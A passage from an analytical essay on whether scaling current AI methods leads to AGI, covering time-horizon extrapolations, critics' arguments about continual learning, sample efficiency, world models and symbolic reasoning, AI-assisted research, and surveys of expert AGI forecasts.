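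Forecasters use such a trend by picking a horizon that would matter, such as a month of work, and calculating when the trend will reach it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of when AI will automate research, used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Anthropic suggested in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that, if the trend holds, AI systems could by 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks.

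The dates depend heavily on which past period one extrapolates from. Simple extrapolation from 12 hours in February 2026, counting a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000, gives these results.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | 8-fold | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 | January 2030 |

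All three lines depend on the assumption that each doubling will be as easy as the last. One forecaster might expect the doublings to speed up, because someone who can manage a six-month project needs few new skills for a twelve-month one. Another might expect them to slow down, because long projects involve judgements that nobody can score quickly. Measuring tasks in hours of human work can't settle this disagreement, since equal steps in the logarithm of time need not be equal steps in ability.

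The table also gives the date for a 50% success rate on tasks like METR's. It doesn't give a date for AGI unless success at such tasks carries over to teaching, management and the other work that OpenAI's charter covers. A forecaster who only wants to predict when agents can complete long software projects needs neither that assumption nor a theory of intelligence.

### When a line over time is evidence about compute

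Both yardsticks measure progress over time, while the scaling thesis is about compute. A rising trend supports the thesis only if growth in compute caused it. But developers also found better algorithms, collected better data and hired more researchers during those years. When several possible causes grow together, the trend alone isn't enough to tell which of them caused the progress.

When compute and algorithms improve together, the index's past trend doesn't show how fast it would rise if developers stopped adding compute. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year while the index rises by 15 points a year. Once developers stopped adding compute, the index would stop rising if compute had caused all of the progress, keep rising by 15 points a year if algorithms had, and rise by 7.5 points a year if the two had contributed equally. The last two rates could be lower,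 because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

Aschenbrenner counts better algorithms as well as compute, and estimates that each adds about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) per year. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of scale, as his best example of sceptics being wrong shows. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021), which introduced a benchmark of competition problems, said that larger budgets and models alone would be impractical for achieving strong mathematical reasoning and that new algorithms would probably be necessary. The best score on the benchmark rose from about 5% to 50% within a year and later passed 90%. Those gains refute predictions of slow progress, but they refute the paper's claim about scale alone only if they came without new methods.

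The years after GPT-4 are a better test, because the index rose quickly while training runs grew only slowly. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet the index rose by about 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and it rose faster after April 2024 than before. Larger training runs alone can't explain that. On the whole-recipe reading, inference compute also counts, and it grew enormously with reasoning models. Total compute may therefore still have driven the index, but an advocate would need figures for total compute to show this, and developers don't publish them.

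Comparisons between models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute, as in the experiments on downstream tasks, avoid much of this confusion. They cover smaller models and shorter ranges than the trends over time, but the amount of compute used to train each model is known.

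## Arguments that scaling leaves out a necessary ability

Some of the best-known critics of scaling think AGI requires an ability that today's methods lack and that more compute won't supply. They think average benchmark scores are rising while this ability, which no benchmark measures, stays at zero. They consider the scaling thesis false rather than a category error, since they accept that a machine could be intelligent, and several have started companies to build one.

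### Continual learning

Continual learning is a system's ability to learn from experience after its release and retain what it learns. A language model's parameters stop changing when its developer releases it, so a mistake that a user corrects in one conversation can recur in the next. Chatbots that seem to remember their users are looking up stored notes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories, so he tattoos clues on his body.

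Developers can't simply keep training a model after release. A network's knowledge is spread across its parameters, so adjusting them for a new task tends to overwrite older knowledge. Researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks over 35 years ago, and Transformer mentions some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models. Critics therefore doubt that more compute will help, because a model with ten times the parameters still stops learning at release and still forgets if its training resumes.

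Patel (2025) popularised the argument in a June essay. He had spent over 100 hours building tools to tidy podcast transcripts and choose clips, short language tasks that ought to suit a language model, and he rated the results five out of ten. He mainly complained that he couldn't get the models to improve, whereas his human editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves. He compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each pupil at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

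Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described the missing process to Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. During the day, a person builds up something like a context window, the text that a model can use at one time. During sleep, the brain distils some of it into lasting changes. Language models lack this second stage. Karpathy called the remaining problems "tractable" and estimated, by intuition, that they would take about a decade to solve.

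In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that an intelligent system learns by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. He argued that a language model learns what people did in various situations, but the text doesn't define whether those actions were right. Patel replied that reinforcement learning gives models the goal of solving mathematics problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is mostly computation, while the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned from the world.

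Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning. *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, reports that he considers forgetting "totally curable" and thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. So even he thinks neural networks could learn continually, but that current methods leave this ability out.

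The best reply is that a model may not need to change its parameters to learn. Models already learn within a conversation, and Patel noticed that after he rewrote several bad paragraphs, a model would start to suggest good ones. If the context could hold months of work, those lessons would last for months. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates how long a context this would take. A screen recording at two frames per second uses a million tokens in about half an hour. Ten billion tokens would hold eight months of continuous recording, or nearly three years of working hours. A record of only what an employee reads and thinks might need about 35 million tokens a year.

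Epoch AI reported that context windows had been growing 30-fold a year, a rate that would take them from one million tokens to ten billion in under three years. Storing that much context would be difficult, however. Patel put the working memory of Meta's Llama 3 70B at about 320 kilobytes per token, so ten billion tokens would take up 3.2 petabytes, over 20,000 times as much as the model itself. More memory-efficient designs can reduce this greatly. Models also have to use a long context effectively, and Epoch AI notes that models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes lost large sums well before their contexts were full.

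Storing notes is a less demanding option. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it does not. *When Memories Get Good* reports that newer models are better at ignoring notes that don't apply, and predicts that notes and long contexts will become quite useful for this purpose during 2026 and 2027. Patel objects that a written summary loses tacit knowledge. For example, the programming tool Claude Code sometimes undid an improvement that he and the model had worked out together, because its summary left out the reason for it.

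Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that people on the job mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust, which is close to reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each case, but he thinks these are differences of degree and are shrinking.

Other researchers are working on the parameters directly. Google's Nested Learning divides a network into layers that change quickly, to absorb new information, and layers that change slowly, to protect old knowledge. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told *Transformer* that Nested Learning probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". Google's largest test model had 1.3 billion parameters, and the tests didn't check whether it could pick up new skills in real settings. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives a more hopeful assessment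 of whether such methods will scale.

Long contexts and notes are a good answer when the lesson can be written down, such as a client's preferences or the layout of a program, but a weaker one for skills that take practice. One way to test this would be to give an AI system and a new employee the same job for six months and compare how much each improved. Patel expects gradual progress, and predicted in a later essay that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

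### Learning from few examples

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that the most fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". People learn from far less data, and what they learn is more robust. He expected a hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform everything, so he concluded that AI was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers".

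AI systems are trained on far more data than people learn from. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on limited text, allows 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 13. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Llama 3 also learned many languages and much of the world's recorded knowledge. But driving shows a similar gap. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that its writer needed 50 supervised hours before her driving test, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered over 200 million miles, and billions more in simulation.

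Scaling laws suggest that larger models learn more efficiently, but that size alone won't close the gap with children. By the published Chinchilla constants, even an infinitely large model would need about 320 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, compared with the 1.4 trillion that DeepMind used. That is only a 4.4-fold reduction, and still over 2,000 times what a child hears. The calculation extrapolates a formula well beyond its data and applies to one training recipe, but it supports Sutskever against the pretraining-only reading.

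Defenders of scaling often reply that a child doesn't start from nothing, because evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But he doubts it for mathematics and programming, because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared us. Patel adds that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. He thinks evolution supplied a way of learning more than it supplied knowledge. Karpathy, who calls pretraining a "crappy evolution", answers that pretraining supplies both, because a model also acquires circuits that let it learn from examples in its prompt.

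A child also sees and touches things, and a child's eyes may take in as many bytes in a few years as a language model's training text contains. But children born blind still learn to speak and reason, with far less text than a language model is trained on.

A better reply is that AI companies can tolerate inefficient learning. In his answer to Patel, Greenblatt estimated that a human lifetime takes perhaps 3×10^23 FLOP of computation, and he expected training runs to reach 10^27 FLOP soon, over 3,000 times as much. A company also trains a model once and then runs millions of copies, whereas every surgeon has to go through medical school. Greenblatt therefore expects AI systems to automate AI research before they learn as efficiently as the best people.

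Training on many examples can make up for inefficient learning when many customers want a skill and developers can produce practice material for it in bulk. This works less well for one company's unusual accounts or a new disease with twelve known patients, because the necessary examples don't exist. How much the inefficiency matters in practice therefore depends on how much valuable work involves tasks with few examples. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, the inefficiency counts against a system even if it matters little commercially.

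### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 after saying, as Transformer quotes him, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts how a situation will change and how an action would affect it. Much of what people know about objects never gets written down, so more text won't supply it. Video contains it, but a system trained to predict every pixel wastes most of its resources on details such as the movement of each leaf.

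His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which works roughly like this:

1. One network turns part of a video into a compact list of numbers, its representation.
2. Another network produces a representation of a missing or later part.
3. A predictor tries to derive the second representation from the first, and training reduces its error.

Because the error is the difference between representations, the system can ignore unpredictable details. Training must prevent both networks from giving every scene the same representation, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. With good representations, a robot can compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

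Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the main evidence that LeCun's approach works. Meta trained it on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot using it could then move objects it had never encountered. That is impressive for so little robot data, though the tasks were short. LeCun has since founded AMI Labs to develop the approach.

The mathematical version of the argument concerns cause and effect. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) uses a standard result in statistics, that observations alone can't generally determine what an intervention would do. For example, if a boiler's pressure and the needle on its gauge always rise together, the records would look the same whether the pressure moved the needle or the needle moved the pressure. To tell which, someone would have to push the needle by hand or already know how gauges work. More records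 of the same kind wouldn't help, so Thomas concludes that progress towards AGI is limited by theory, not by data or scale.

The result is correct, but it applies to learning from observation alone. The text that models read includes millions of reports by people who pushed the needle, along with their explanations. Models trained by reinforcement learning also act and observe the results, at least inside a computer. Thomas accepts that extra causal assumptions can solve the problem, and a model could get those from human writing. Sutton would object that the model is only repeating other people's knowledge of the world, which may be true, but the model would still give the right answer about the gauge.

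LeCun's forecasts about what models can learn from text have also done badly. In 2022 he said that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Aschenbrenner pointed out in *Situational Awareness* that, a year later, GPT-4 handled such questions easily. The argument that text isn't enough is stronger for manual jobs, since describing how to fold a shirt is much easier than folding one. Whether AGI has to do such jobs depends on how it is defined.

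JEPA is a large neural network that improves with more video, so its success would count against scaling language models but not against scaling neural networks in general. Google DeepMind and other leading companies are also building world models, which makes it harder to say what counts as "roughly today's methods".

### Symbols and variables

Marcus's argument is older than language models. People can learn a rule with a variable in it, such as "whatever the number is, repeat it", and apply it to any number. In the 1990s, Marcus trained simple networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. Given 1111, which is odd, the networks would output 1110. The connections that produced the last digit had learned only to produce 0, and training on more even numbers would have reinforced this. Marcus concluded that AI needs built-in machinery for variables and rules, and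 he has long recommended neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols.

The experiment exposed a weakness in those networks, but the result doesn't carry over directly to Transformers. In Marcus's network, each digit had its own connections, so what the network learned about one position couldn't help with another. A Transformer applies the same operations at every position. Transformers still make mistakes in long calculations, however, and the reasoning models that failed on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles did so even when the researchers gave them the procedure.

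On the whole-recipe reading, a model can also write and run a program. Programs are made of variables and rules, so the system gets what Marcus wanted without anyone building it into the network. Marcus argued in July 2025 that o3 and Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI in this way. He has a point, since a code interpreter isn't a neural network and pretraining alone didn't produce one. But developers added it to existing language models without the new architecture he had called for, and scaling made the models much better at using it. His argument is strong against the pretraining-only reading but weak against the whole-recipe reading.

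The model still has to translate a messy problem into exact terms before the program runs. Golsefid's models failed at that step when they calculated answers to questions with impossible premises, and an interpreter would have run their faulty calculations as written.

### An intractability theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that nobody can create human-like intelligence by learning from data in any practical amount of time. They imagine an engineer with unlimited access to examples of human behaviour and the best possible learning method. The engineer wants a program of limited size that behaves appropriately somewhat more often than it would by chance.

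1. Computer scientists have studied a problem in which one receives samples and must decide between two cases. In one, a small program fits the samples perfectly. In the other, no small program does better than chance.
2. This problem is known to be intractable, which means that the time needed to solve it grows too fast for any realistic computer, given widely accepted assumptions.
3. If the engineer's method worked efficiently, one could run it on the samples and test the program it produced. A program that beat chance would reveal the first case, and failure would reveal the second.
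4. That would solve the intractable problem efficiently, so the engineer's method can't exist.

If the theorem applied to real AI development, no increase in compute would be enough, because the compute required would always grow faster. Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. It requires the engineer's method to work for any distribution of situations and behaviours, including ones designed to be as hard as possible, whereas human behaviour is one highly structured distribution. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that this distribution is hard to learn, and account for a real learning system's inductive biases, which are its built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others.

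Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the theorem as a limit on scaling. Finding the shortest route through many towns is also intractable in the worst case, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day. The theorem also sets a low bar for success, and language models already meet it by responding appropriately to human text far more often than chance. Human text of the lengths they handle today therefore can't be among the intractable cases. Van Rooij's team could answer that longer and more varied situations might still be out of reach, but that would be a prediction that the theorem doesn't prove.

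### Abilities that critics once called missing

Defenders of scaling reply to all such lists that critics have said before that language models lacked some essential ability, and the models then acquired it through scale or a fairly modest change. Standard examples include GPT-4's answers about objects on tables, the rapid gains on competition mathematics, Marcus's 2022 warning that deep learning was hitting a wall, and the low early scores on ARC-AGI.

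This record is a reason to be cautious about claiming that models will never gain a particular ability. But it is also selective, because people remember the abilities that arrived, and those are mostly ones that could be scored. Long-term memory, for example, didn't arrive between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It is also unclear what counts as a modest change. Patel observes that training models on checkable mathematics and programming problems seems simple in hindsight, yet it took about two years to get from GPT-4 to o1.

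Another reply is that new ideas will need large computers anyway, which Sutskever partly disputes. He told Patel that AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the deep learning boom, ran on two chips, and that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the Transformer became standard only because researchers tested it at increasing scales, and asked how a company with 50 ideas could find the right one without that much compute. Khatri's finding that some methods look better in small runs and worse in large ones supports Patel's objection.

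Karpathy's reconstruction of LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits suggests that both algorithms and scale matter. He told Patel that applying 33 years of better algorithms halved the network's error, but further gains took ten times more training data and longer training. This is a good reason to invest in compute, but it gives the scaling thesis only limited support, since an advocate who says the next idea will need compute has accepted that a new idea is needed.

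### AI systems in the search for new methods

Perhaps scaled systems will find whatever is missing. In March 2026, Sam Altman said he would bet that there is "another new architecture to find" that would improve on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on LSTMs, the networks that researchers previously used for text. Marcus reports in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that Altman would use AI to help look for it. Marcus treats this as a retreat, since Altman had said in early 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But Marcus's quotation has several cuts, and he added the words about AI's help himself, in brackets. In the part he quotes, Altman predicts a better architecture but doesn't say that AGI depends on it.

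Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that AI does a growing share of their research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. The same month, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

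These figures measure how much work AI does, but inventing an architecture as important as the Transformer would be unusual work. When Karpathy wrote a small chatbot program in 2025, coding models kept trying to replace his custom method for coordinating chips with the standard one. He told Patel that they were poor at "code that has never been written before". Models have improved a great deal since, but the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 had a similar weakness. They handled the engineering well but chose ideas badly.

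In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that AI research will accelerate out of control. Naam estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simplest model, each improvement leads to another that is a fixed fraction of its size. The loop sustains itself only if that fraction is at least 1, so Naam's estimate implies a fraction between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, an initial gain of 1 leads to further gains of 0.2, 0.04 and so on, for a total of 1.25. At 0.1, the total is 1.11. AI would therefore speed up progress somewhat, but by less with each round. Naam admits that the data are poor and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

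Even if he is right, AI could still help find one missing method, because that doesn't require a runaway loop. Kokotajlo, in his reply to Patel, expected that automating programming would speed up algorithmic research enough to bring flexible continual learning forward from about 2032 to 2028. His forecast assumes that programming is a large part of what holds this research back. If researchers mainly lack good ideas, or have to wait months for each experiment, faster programming will help less.

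If AI systems did find the missing method, both sides could claim to have been right. Scaling would have led to AGI through a discovery made by the scaled systems, and the critics would have been correct that AGI needed more than the methods of 2026.

### What researchers expect

Critics most often quote a figure from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Taken literally, "current approaches" included reasoning models, so the question covered something close to the whole-recipe reading. But OpenAI had released o1 only a few months earlier, and many respondents may have been thinking of larger pretraining runs. Respondents also chose to take part, and an academic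 sample may differ from researchers at the companies that do the scaling. The survey is good evidence that scepticism was common in early 2025 but only weak evidence of what researchers think now.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a different question in April and May 2026 and published the answers that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its demanding definition of AGI required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047. The experts' two medians together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

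That question tested neither reading of the scaling thesis, because an expert who expects a new architecture to produce AGI in 2045 would give the same answer as one who expects larger versions of today's systems to do so. The late dates suggest that many panellists don't expect the current approach to produce AGI quickly. But the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

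Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole field of AGI forecasting for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute had all moved towards earlier dates. They disclose that language models did most of the drafting, with people directing and checking it. The largest expert survey they cite has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the previous survey, but its respondents answered in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Forecasting models based on compute put AGI in the 2030s. They come closest to testing the scaling thesis, but they mostly rest on the assumption that compute drives progress, so their results can't confirm the thesis.

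Sarma and colleagues also found that forecasters have almost no track record, because forecasts of AGI can't yet be checked. Differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.
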